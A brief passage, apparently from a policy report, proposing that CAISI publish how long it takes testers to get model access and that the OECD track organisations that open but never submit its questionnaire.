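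CAISI and the OECD could collect some of the evidence on friction themselves. CAISI could publish the time between its first request for a model and the day its testers get access. The OECD could count how many organisations open its questionnaire but never submit it, and ask them why.
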